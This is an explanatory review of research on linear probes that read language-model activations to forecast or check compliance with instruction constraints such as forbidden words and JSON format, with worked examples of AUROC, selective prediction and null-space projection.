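# Linear probes for instruction-constraint satisfaction in language models: what they detect and how to test it

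## Constraints, hidden activations and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's hidden activations, the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Some researchers have trained probes to detect whether an answer obeys a demand that the prompt makes on its form, wording or content. Suppose a user types "Write a resume. Do not use the words resume, software, engineer." and the model's answer begins "Jane Doe, software engineer, six years in payment systems". It may be a good resume, but it breaks the rule by using "software" and "engineer". A probe could in principle detect this failure from the activations alone, either before the model starts writing or after it finishes.

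### Tasks, constraints and checkers

In this prompt, "Write a resume" is the task and the ban on three words is the constraint. All word bans belong to one constraint type, whichever words they name. An answer complies when it meets the constraint, and a checker tests whether it does. For banned words, the checker can be a few lines of code that search the answer for each word, but someone has to decide whether "engineering" counts as "engineer".

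Such constraints usually come from the benchmark IFEval. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) defined 25 constraint types and wrote 541 prompts, each with at least one constraint. The types include answering in JSON, avoiding commas, writing at least a given number of sentences and ending with a set phrase. To build the prompts, they added one to three random constraints to a base task and used a language model to remove contradictory combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words. They then varied the wording automatically and edited every prompt by hand.

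Programs can check constraints easily and consistently, but they sometimes make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a particular postscript. If a model puts the postscript in bold, it adds asterisks around the words, and a plain string match marks a complying answer as a failure. They therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. The loose checker tries eight versions of the answer, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, any combination of these, or nothing, and passes the answer if any version complies. This corrects the postscript error, but it can also pass an answer that exceeds its word limit, because removing a line can bring it under the limit. These errors matter for probes because the checker's results are the labels used to train them. Strictly speaking, a probe learns to predict whether the checker will pass an answer,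 not whether the answer satisfies the constraint.

When a simple program can't check whether a response satisfies a constraint, researchers use a second language model. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,012 questions with constraints, such as a request for code without comments, that conflict with habits models learn in training. Their first judge model matched human-verified scores 88% of the time. Agreement rose to 98% after they chose a different judge for each constraint type and rewrote its instructions.

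Leading models score close to the maximum on IFEval. In 2023 GPT-4 met every constraint on 77% of the prompts under the strict rule. *OpenCompass* (2026), a description of an evaluation platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists GPT-5 at 94.6%, Kimi-K2.5 at 93.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 92.8%. Even Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with about four billion parameters, reaches 88.5%. A score of 94.6% on 541 prompts leaves 29 failures, which is very few for training a classifier to tell failures from successes.

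IFBench, a newer benchmark, adds 58 constraint types, some awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard in November 2026 with 83.3%. Scores do not simply follow general ability. Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, reported in May 2026 that the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them ranked near the top of a broad index of capability.

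Conversations with several constraints are harder still. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three constraints over four to ten user turns and includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks with program checkers, and the average across models was 25.1%. That average fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three because models had more chances to miss one, while the share of individual constraints met stayed roughly level.

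The best-known probe study, *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024), used older and weaker models than any of these. It attached each of five constraint types from IFEval to the same 100 tasks and tested four chat models from 2023 and 2024. The resume prompt above is a shortened version of one from the study. The table gives all five constraints for that task and, for two of the models, the share of the roughly 100 answers per constraint type, across all tasks, that complied.

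| Constraint type | Demand attached to the resume task | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | Use "skills", "technology" and "career" | 79% | 94% |
| Forbidden words | Avoid "resume", "software", "engineer" and "experience" | 19% | 32% |
| Word frequency | Use "qualifications" at least twice | 86% | 100% |
| Placeholders | Include at least five placeholders in square brackets | 76% | 87% |
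| Fixed ending | Close on a given sentence | 24% | 14% |

These rates are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, but they still matter for interpreting the probe results because they describe the answers that Heo and colleagues' probes were trained on. The forbidden words are often words from the task itself, which may be why the models did so badly at avoiding them.

### Tokens, layers and activations

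A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a correction to each list and adds it on. In symbols, if r(ℓ) is the list for one token as it enters layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) is that layer's output, then

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ).

An activation, also called a "hidden state" or "representation", is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The model in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers. Researchers train a simple classifier on activations from a chosen layer and token rather than on all of these numbers, and both choices can change the result.

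The choice of token matters because, in these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at the last token of the prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt, including the ban on "software", but none of the answer, because the model hasn't generated any of it yet. The model uses the final layer's activation at that token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the first token of the answer, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

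### The probe

Write h for the chosen activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b.

The vector of weights w is the probe direction, because the score rises as an activation moves along it. A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)),

which one can read as the estimated probability of compliance. Take a toy activation with three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The products are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which sum to 1.1; adding b gives a score of 0.6, and the sigmoid turns that into p = 0.65.

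To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, stores one activation for each, and labels it 1 if the answer passed the checker and 0 if it failed. The researcher then adjusts w and b to make p high for the passes and low for the failures, by minimizing the average penalty over the examples. The penalty is usually −log p for a complying answer and −log(1 − p) for a failing one. In the toy case, it is 0.44 if the answer complied and 1.04 if it failed. This method is called logistic regression, and it isn't specific to constraints. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses it on each layer's activations in models that write plans, with "valid action" and "invalid action" as the labels.

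A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because a linear classifier with far more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Control tasks measure this capacity directly. Heo and colleagues trained a probe with thousands of weights on about 350 labelled prompts (70 of their 100 tasks, with five constraint types). They used weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and scored the probe on the 30 tasks left out of training.

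*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the design of language models makes linear probes likely to work, even though the probes are simple and the models are complicated. Parts of a model apply linear maps to its activations, most obviously the last step, which turns an activation into scores for the next token. According to the paper, any feature that the model reads through such a map must occupy the same small set of directions whatever the surrounding text, so a linear probe can find it.

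They also trained a small model on division modulo 97 with a non-linear output stage instead of a linear last step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A failed linear probe is thus weak evidence that the information is missing, which is why *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* trains a small neural network alongside each linear probe. The theoretical argument covers only features that the model itself reads out linearly, and experiments are needed to settle whether compliance is such a feature.

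### Forecasting probes and checking probes

The same formula serves two purposes. A forecasting probe takes its activation before the answer begins, normally at the last token of the prompt, and predicts whether the model's own answer will comply. A checking probe takes its activation during or after an answer and estimates whether that text complies. These names are not standard. Researchers usually call both kinds "probes", so readers have to check the methods section to find out which token the activation came from.

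Heo and colleagues report results for a "first token", a "middle token" and a "last token". The name "first token" can mislead, because it refers to the model's state after it has read the entire prompt. A probe on that state is a forecasting probe, while probes on the other two, halfway through the answer and at its end, are checking probes. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on length constraints, makes a similar division but takes its early reading at the first token the model generates, when the model has produced one token of the answer but hardly any of its content. It also relates the activation to the length of the answer, whereas the other papers use a pass or a fail.

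The two kinds of probe need different data. A forecasting probe needs labels from the same model's answers, because another model might comply with a prompt where this one fails. It also helps if the model generates its answers without randomness. Heo and colleagues had their models always choose the highest-scoring token, so each prompt had exactly one answer and one label. If a model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt may lead to a pass on one run and a failure on the next, so the best possible forecast is a probability.

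A checking probe can also work on a supplied answer, a text that researchers feed through the model as if it were the model's own, whoever wrote it. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses supplied answers in a benchmark with two versions. One version contains answers that the models produced naturally. The other contains correct, wrong and subtly wrong answers of similar length, because natural answers that passed often differed in length from those that failed, so length could reveal whether an answer was correct.

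In the resume example, a checking probe at the end of the page reads activations from after the word "software" has appeared, so it needs only some trace of a match between the banned list and the page. A forecasting probe reads activations from before the page is written, when there is no match to detect. If it does better than chance, it must be using something about the prompt, or about how the model has processed the prompt, that correlates with later failure.

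### Accuracy, base rates and AUROC

The simplest way to score a probe is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right after a threshold turns its scores into predictions, for instance "will comply" whenever p is above 0.5. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of answers that comply. If 80 of 100 answers comply, a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "will comply" has an accuracy of 80%. The table above contains more extreme cases, such as LLaMA-2-7B-chat on forbidden words, where always outputting "will fail" is right 81% of the time.

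A high base rate also inflates F1, the measure used in the study of planning models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the probe finds). At a base rate of 80%, a probe that always predicts "will comply" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. A high base rate similarly inflates raw agreement between language-model judges. Xu and colleagues found that two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items, but about 90% of the items passed whichever judge was used, and agreement was only moderate after a correction for chance.

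One remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on complying answers and its accuracy on failing answers. A probe that always predicts "will comply" gets 100% of the first group right and none of the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate.

The commonest measure in this literature is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It needs no threshold. It is the chance that a complying answer, picked at random, has a higher score than a failing answer picked at random, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three complying answers the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing answers the values 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a complying answer with a failing one:

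| | Failing, 0.6 | Failing, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complying, 0.9 | higher | higher |
| Complying, 0.7 | higher | higher |
| Complying, 0.4 | lower | higher |

The complying answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five answers correctly. This accuracy of 60% is no better than always predicting "will comply". Its balanced accuracy is 58%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises accuracy to 80% but doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

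The constant predictor gives every answer the same score, so every pair is a tie. Each tie counts as half, which makes the AUROC 0.5 at any base rate. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that failing answers tend to score higher than compliant ones. AUROC doesn't show whether a p of 0.65 corresponds to a 65% chance of compliance. It also can't be computed unless some answers comply and others fail. Phi-3-mini complied with every word-frequency constraint in Heo and colleagues' data, so they had to leave that cell of their results blank. Having only a few failures is nearly as much of a problem. In the example with six pairs, one reversal moves the AUROC by 0.17, so a reported value needs a confidence interval.

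Researchers have used probes to predict constraint compliance with AUROCs well above 0.5, and there are three competing explanations for what the probes detect. The first is that the model's activations encode whether it will comply before it answers, and a forecasting probe detects that state. The second is that the activations contain a different compliance signal for each kind of constraint, so no single probe direction works for all of them. The third, more sceptical explanation is that the probes detect other cues, such as the type of constraint or the length of the answer, that happen to correlate with compliance in the data.

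## The view that a model registers compliance before it answers

Heo and colleagues, working at Apple, hold that after a model reads the resume prompt, and before it writes a word, its activations already contain information about whether the answer will break the ban, and that a linear probe can extract it. They call this "knowing internally", which they define as having activations that encode information correlated with success at following the instruction. They call the probe direction the "instruction-following dimension". In their discussion, they go further than the definition and suggest that language models "may possess an inherent ability to predict" whether they will comply.

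If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt and the model's weights determine the whole answer, including whether it complies. This is a reason to expect some information about compliance to be present before the model answers. But it proves little, because the outcome depends on the prompt's text in the same way, and the text is hardly a forecast. The interesting claim is that, by the end of the prompt, the model has turned the relevant information into a form that a weighted sum can read.

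### One hundred tasks, five constraints

IFEval is poorly suited to testing this claim because it gives each constraint type its own set of about 20 tasks. A probe trained on it might learn to distinguish emails from poems instead of passes from failures. Heo and colleagues avoid this with IFEval-simple, which uses the same 100 tasks for all five constraint types. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, which include a haiku about a sunset, a manual for a smartwatch and an explanation of photosynthesis. The details of each constraint change with the task. For a joke about programmers, the forbidden words are "joke" and "programmers" and the required words are "humor", "code" and "life", so memorizing one list of words wouldn't help a probe much.

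Heo and colleagues chose constraint types they thought likely to come up in real applications and left out those they considered impractical, such as avoiding punctuation. They used only single constraints that a program can check.

The four models were LLaMA-2-chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. Heo and colleagues trained probes on an "early", a "middle" and a "last" layer of each. These were layers 14, 26 and 32 in three of the models and layers 16, 32 and 40 in the larger LLaMA.

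Heo and colleagues describe the signal at the end of the prompt as lying in the model's "input embedding space", but they took their earliest readings at layer 14 or 16, by which point the model has run at least two-fifths of its layers. The phrase is easy to misread because an input embedding is usually the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before the first layer, and it is the same for a given token in every prompt. Chat prompts normally end with the same formatting marker, so a probe on true input embeddings at that position would get identical numbers every time and have an AUROC of 0.5.

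They repeated the split into 70 training tasks and 30 test tasks with five random seeds. For example, a probe could be trained on forbidden-word constraints in resumes and recipes, then tested on forbidden-word constraints in a sonnet about Venice. The training data included every constraint type but none of the test tasks.

### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen tasks. The first three columns of numbers come from forecasting probes and the last two from checking probes at the early layer.

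| Model | End of prompt, early layer | End of prompt, middle layer | End of prompt, last layer | Halfway through answer | End of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The forecasting probes at the early layer reached 0.74 to 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 across seeds. These values are well above chance, even though the probes' input included none of the answer and their training data included none of the test tasks.

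Heo and colleagues describe the differences between layers as slight, with a small advantage for the early layer. That is fair for three of the models, where AUROC differs by 0.05 or less between the best and worst layers, but in Phi-3-mini it falls from 0.85 at the middle layer to 0.65 at the last.

Heo and colleagues most stress the comparison between probes at the end of the prompt, which forecast compliance, and probes at the end of the answer, which check it. The later probes do no better, even though the whole text is available by then, including any forbidden word. They conclude that the model may already "know" the outcome before it starts. But an AUROC of 0.73 is poor for a probe applied after the answer is complete, since a few lines of code could find the forbidden word. The similar scores may be due as much to weak checking by the later probes as to good forecasting by the earlier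 ones.

The scores fall to between 0.54 and 0.58 halfway through the answer and recover by the end, which is harder to fit into this view. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle of an answer mostly contain information about the next token, which crowds out information about compliance. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

They also looked for the signal without a probe, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, ignoring labels. They computed two such directions from the training tasks and plotted the test tasks along them. For the three keyword constraint types, passes and failures tended to fall in different parts of the plot. This makes it less likely that the probes succeed only because they have thousands of weights to adjust. The separation was weaker when the plot included all five constraint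 types.

Heo and colleagues' probes fell close to chance on constraint types absent from training, so they don't claim that one direction predicts compliance with every constraint. Their definition of knowing is also broad enough that a probe could satisfy it just by recognizing the constraint type, since models violate some types far more often than others.

### Why wording would matter

If a model's state at the end of the prompt determines much of the outcome, that could help explain why models break clear rules. Heo and colleagues propose that small changes in wording move the activation toward success or failure, and that this is often why prompt engineering works, even when the new prompt asks for the same thing.

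To test this, they took 20 prompts with forbidden words and wrote five versions of each prompt for each of three kinds of change. The first kind replaced the task with one that should be more familiar to the model. The second made the constraint easier, for instance by shortening a list of keywords. The third reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning. For each kind of change, they averaged the activations of the five versions and subtracted the activation of the original prompt. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the probe direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

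In both LLaMA models, rewording aligned more closely with the probe direction than the other changes did. Heo and colleagues infer that the direction reflects how a prompt is phrased more than how hard it is. The evidence is thin because it covers one constraint type and two closely related models. It is also limited to activations, since they don't report whether the prompts that moved toward success produced more compliant answers. The same pattern would appear if the probe were only responding to wording.

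Wording remains a practical problem for newer models. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues point out that high scores on IFEval don't guarantee reliable behaviour for real users, who vary their phrasing and context. Their metric, reliable@k, measures whether a model performs consistently across "cousin prompts", which are similar requests with small differences. If phrasing does decide many outcomes, cousin prompts would be a good test for a forecasting probe, because the task and the constraint stay nearly the same while the result may change.

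### Forecasting failures of format

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) reached a similar view by asking a broader question, whether activations from the prompt can predict properties of the whole output, such as which option a model will choose after writing out its reasoning or whether it will refuse a request. Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear probe at the last token of the prompt in the 18th of 32 layers.

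Two of the properties were format constraints. Ashok and May took questions from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and TriviaQA and asked the model to answer either in exactly three numbered bullet points or in JSON with fixed fields, including a short answer and a list of entities. The probe's task was to predict whether the output would follow the format.

This design has an advantage over the pooled test on IFEval-simple because Ashok and May report bullet points and JSON separately, so every prompt within each result carries the same constraint type. A probe that separates passes from failures must therefore be detecting something that differs between questions, rather than the constraint type.

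Other results from the same work support the idea that the signal forms as the model reads. On CosmoQA, a multiple-choice dataset, probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question predicted the model's eventual choice at close to chance. Accuracy rose gradually through the question, then jumped at the final tokens. Ashok and May also compared versions of Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes did better on the larger models. This is some support for the view, although 70 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models.

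Ashok and May found that early layers gave poor predictions and that the better choice between middle and late layers depended on the dataset. Much of the apparent disagreement with Heo and colleagues probably comes from different uses of the word "early". The layer that Heo and colleagues call early is the 14th of 32, nearly halfway through the model and only four layers before the one that Ashok and May used most.

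When Ashok and May trained the probes to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, however, accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can only use what the activations already encode, and that a model which lacks a fact has no internal sign of its error. By this reasoning, compliance with a format is a more promising target for a probe, because the prompt contains everything needed to judge it.

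### Letting the probe withhold a prediction

Ashok and May's probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is high. Otherwise it defers, and the model goes on to write its answer. Confidence is the estimated probability of the more likely label. If the estimated chance of compliance is p = 0.2, the prediction is "will fail" with a confidence of 0.8.

They set the threshold on a validation set, which is a group of labelled examples kept out of training. For a threshold q, let

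accuracy(q) = (correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q).

They choose the lowest threshold q for which this is at least 0.9. Coverage is the share of cases at or above that threshold. If no threshold qualifies, the probe defers on every case.

Take a toy validation set of ten cases. The probe is right at confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.68, and wrong at 0.80, 0.61 and 0.55. Here are four of the possible thresholds:

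| Threshold | Predictions made | Correct | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.68 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.86 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |

The rule selects a threshold of 0.86, so the probe makes a prediction for half of the ten cases. Accuracy across all ten was only 70%, and the gain comes entirely from deferring on the less certain half. The threshold can also depend on a single example. If the prediction at 0.97 had been wrong, no threshold would have reached 90% accuracy, and the probe would have deferred on every case.

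Ashok and May present this as a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a classifier's scores into guarantees. The standard method gives each validation case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. For n cases and a permitted error rate ε, the cutoff is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 validation cases and a target of 90% (ε = 0.1), the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the method keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

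If the new case comes from the same pool as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is among those kept. This guarantee requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It no longer applies when the probe is used on a new kind of question.

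This guarantee, however, covers the set of labels that the method keeps, which can contain both "will comply" and "will fail". Suppose that out of 100 new cases, 60 keep both labels and 40 keep only one, which is wrong in 10 cases. The set contains the true label in 90 of the 100 cases, but the single predictions are right only 75% of the time. A warning system depends on those single predictions. The threshold rule that Ashok and May use targets the accuracy of these predictions directly, but it tunes q until the validation accuracy looks good enough, without correcting for the possibility that the accuracy is high by chance. The standard guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and accuracy on new cases can fall below 90%.

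### The 84% figure and the missing base rate

The formatting probes did better on bullet points than on JSON, where the accuracy of their confident predictions went as low as 84%. Ashok and May report that the JSON probes made predictions on just over 8% of cases in two of the three question collections and deferred on every case in the third.

For example, if the probe has a coverage of 8% and an accuracy of 84%, it makes 80 predictions on 1,000 questions, of which about 67 are right and 13 wrong. It makes no prediction on the other 920 questions.

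Whether 67 out of 80 is a good result depends on the base rate, which Ashok and May don't report for either format. An accuracy of 84% would be a substantial improvement on guessing if half of the JSON answers complied, but if 84% complied, always predicting "will comply" would be just as accurate and would cover all 1,000 questions. Ashok and May balanced the two labels when sampling the toxic comments data, but they don't describe doing so for the formats. The fairest comparison would use the base rate among the 80 confident cases, since the probe may have picked out questions where the outcome is nearly always the same.

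Accuracy also doesn't show how often the probe predicted compliance and how often it predicted failure. If all 80 predictions were "will comply", the probe would have issued no warnings. Judging it as a warning system requires the number of failures it flagged, the number it missed and the number of false alarms.

Ashok and May also found that probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer, but the correlation between accuracy and output length was only −0.061. Length therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in whether a prediction was right (r² ≈ 0.0037), so this is weak evidence that long answers are harder to forecast.

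### Acting before any text exists

Forecasting could let a system intervene before the model gives a bad answer. Heo and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that must avoid exercises that strain a user's injured knee. If a probe flagged the request, the assistant could reword its prompt or pass the job to a stronger model before the user saw an unsafe plan. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The revised version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, published at the NeurIPS conference, reports that a warning system of this kind reduced jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its safety training, by 91%. Its abstract also lists failures to follow instructions among the behaviours the probes can flag before the first token, but gives no figure for them.

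Later work has searched for such a signal more systematically. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for every layer and each of the last few positions in the prompt, selects one, and evaluates it on the test data only once. It also compares the selected probe with one whose only input is the number of words in the prompt. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Ashok and May report a comparably simple baseline for constraints.

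A warning is also only useful if it comes in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines alarms that run while a model writes and are meant to fire before it gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same text. On Llama and Apertus, the probes fired before most loops. On Mistral, they detected 99% of the failures but showed no clear sign of an approaching loop. On prompts from sources left out of training, one kind of probe gave early warning of only 20% of loops on Llama and 12% on Mistral, although it still raised an alarm on almost every bad answer. A forecasting probe at the end of the prompt can't fire late, but it may also do worse on prompts from unfamiliar sources. Ashok and May tested their probes on unseen datasets for multiple-choice questions and sentiment, with encouraging results, but did not run this test for formats.

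A model that always picks the highest-scoring token will give the same answer to the same prompt, so to retry, the system has to reword the prompt, sample at random or use another model. When a program can check the constraint, a simple alternative to a probe is to let the model finish, run the checker and retry only after a real failure. Compared with this, a probe saves the compute and waiting time spent on the failed answer, and it saves more when the answer is longer.

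The value of a warning depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a probe catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of the answers that would have complied. If 200 out of 1,000 answers fail, the probe raises 120 correct warnings and 80 false ones. With a stronger model that fails 50 times, the same probe raises 30 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings are false.

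## The view that each kind of constraint has its own signal

A warning system would be most useful if its probe worked on any constraint a user might write, including kinds missing from its training data. According to a second view, no single linear probe can do this, because models use different skills to handle each kind of constraint. Broken JSON would then leave a trace in the activations that has little in common with the trace of a forbidden word.

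### Training on some types and testing on another

Heo and colleagues provide the first evidence for this view, although they also argue that models register compliance in advance. In a leave-one-type-out test, they trained a probe on four of their five constraint types and scored it on the fifth. For example, a probe might be trained on required words, word frequency, placeholders and fixed endings, then tested on prompts that forbid words. The average AUROC at the early layers was 0.50 to 0.56, whereas the forecasting probes had reached 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar constraint types.

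Four training types may be too few to identify a general direction, since a probe can succeed on them by using cues that happen to suit only those four. But the averages stayed near chance when Heo and colleagues widened the test to 23 types. This is better evidence, because a cue is much less likely to suit 22 training types by accident.

Some of the individual scores are far below 0.5, such as 0.13 for one category of constraints in Phi-3-mini. That probe ranked the answers mostly in reverse, so flipping its sign would give an AUROC of 0.87. However, knowing to flip it would require labelled answers of the new type.

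A probe's ranking can reverse on a new kind of constraint for a real reason. Answers meet required-word, word-frequency and fixed-ending constraints by repeating material from the prompt, so a probe trained on these constraints may learn to predict repetition. Repeating a forbidden word breaks the constraint, so such a probe would rank answers that break it above answers that follow it.

An AUROC as low as 0.13 can also be luck, because Phi-3-mini failed very rarely on some constraint types. If a type has only one failing answer, the AUROC is the share of complying answers that score higher than the failing one. Random scores would produce 0.13 or less 13% of the time with one failing answer, and about 3% of the time with two. Across 23 types and four models, a few values this low would be unsurprising.

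Reversals also make the averages harder to interpret. One type at 0.13 and another at 0.87 average to 0.50, the same as two types with no signal. The near-chance averages therefore show that a fixed probe doesn't carry over to new types, but the types could still have something in common.

### Nine types of constraint

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) make the fullest case for separate signals in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They conclude that models trained to follow instructions satisfy constraints by coordinating many separate linguistic skills rather than by using one general mechanism. They tested a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on nine constraint types.

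| Constraint type | Versions of the demand | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Six lengths from 30 to 280 characters | A program counts |
| Word count | Every length from 2 to 21 words | A program counts |
| Term inclusion | Use a given word, such as "dog" or "recipe" | A text search |
| Term exclusion | Avoid a given word from the same list | A text search |
| JSON format | JSON about an animal, a vehicle, a fruit and so on | A JSON parser |
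| Topic | World, sports, business or technology | A news dataset |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative | Review datasets |
| Register | Formal or informal | A text-editing dataset |
| Toxicity | Toxic or non-toxic | A dataset of online comments |

Rocchetti and Ferrara trained checking probes on supplied answers. They gathered texts from four language models and from existing collections of web pages, news, reviews and comments. They placed each text after a prompt and ran the pair through the model under study, storing its activations. Supplying the answers let them make exactly half the examples comply, so an uneven base rate can't inflate accuracy. But the probes learn from mismatches that Rocchetti and Ferrara arranged, and a model's own failures may leave different traces in its activations.

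Each failing example paired a text that satisfied one version of a demand with a prompt for another version. For instance, a correct 20-word sentence became a failing answer to a request for five words. The failing texts are therefore as fluent as the complying ones, so a probe can't succeed by detecting garbled language.

They then compared specialist probes, each trained on one constraint type, with a general probe trained on all nine. The general probe consistently did worse. For character count in Llama, the specialist's accuracy was 0.82 and the general probe's was 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5.

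Probes for structural constraints, such as length and format, became accurate in early layers, while probes for constraints on meaning became accurate only in later ones. Accuracy also stayed at baseline until the answer began, which conflicts with the forecasting results of Heo and colleagues.

The most detailed evidence is a transfer matrix, which records how the specialist probe for each constraint type scores on each of the other eight types, giving 72 combinations per model. Transfer was weak overall, with exceptions in clusters of types that call on similar skills. Fully separate signals would produce no transfer anywhere, so Rocchetti and Ferrara argue for skills that several constraints can share. They reject only a single compliance check common to all constraints.

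Llama's probes detected information particular to the constraint, while Qwen's relied heavily on general features of language modelling. A high probe score in Qwen is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents compliance at all.

Research on factual accuracy shows a similar pattern. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven collections of questions to train probes that detect, at the end of an answer, whether it is correct. Probes transferred among three collections of general-knowledge questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. The activations also grouped more by collection than by whether the answer was correct.

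### Removing one probe's information from another

Two probes can score well on different constraints while relying partly on the same information. Rocchetti and Ferrara looked for such overlap with iterative null-space projection, or INLP, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word representations. It works as follows:

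1. Train a linear probe to predict the label, and call its direction w₁.
2. Remove from every activation h the part that lies along w₁, with the formula h′ = h − (w₁·h / w₁·w₁) w₁.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, which gives a direction w₂ at right angles to w₁, and remove that too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe can beat the more common label.

For the toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) and direction w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) from the introduction to probes, w·h = 1.1 and w·w = 0.89, so a single round subtracts 1.1/0.89 ≈ 1.24 times w from h. This gives h′ ≈ (1.01, −1.37, 0.99), and w·h′ = 0. The dot product with w becomes 0 for every other activation too, so the old probe gives them all the same score and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

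One round of INLP seldom removes all the information, because several directions can each carry part of it. The directions INLP collects span the row space, which contains everything this series of probes used. Removing them leaves the null space.

Rocchetti and Ferrara removed the row space of one constraint type and measured how far accuracy fell on another. A raw fall is hard to compare across types, because a probe at 0.95 has more to lose than one at 0.82. They therefore report a normalized drop. With balanced labels, a natural form of it is

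normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

Suppose that removing the word-count directions lowers the character-count probe from 0.82 to 0.66. The probe was 0.32 above chance (0.5) and has lost 0.16 of that, so the normalized drop is 0.5. If a JSON probe falls from 0.95 to 0.79, the raw loss is also 0.16, but the normalized drop is only 0.36. A normalized drop of 1 means that the probe has fallen to chance.

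Removing the directions for one constraint type usually did little damage to the probes for other types, and the dependencies that appeared often ran one way. This asymmetry can easily arise when probes share directions. For example, if the character-count probe uses one direction and the word-count probe uses that direction plus another, removing the word-count directions ruins the character-count probe, but removing the character-count direction leaves the word-count probe with half its information.

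INLP has two weaknesses that limit what one can infer from such results. It can remove too much, and it removes only linear information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49%, a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

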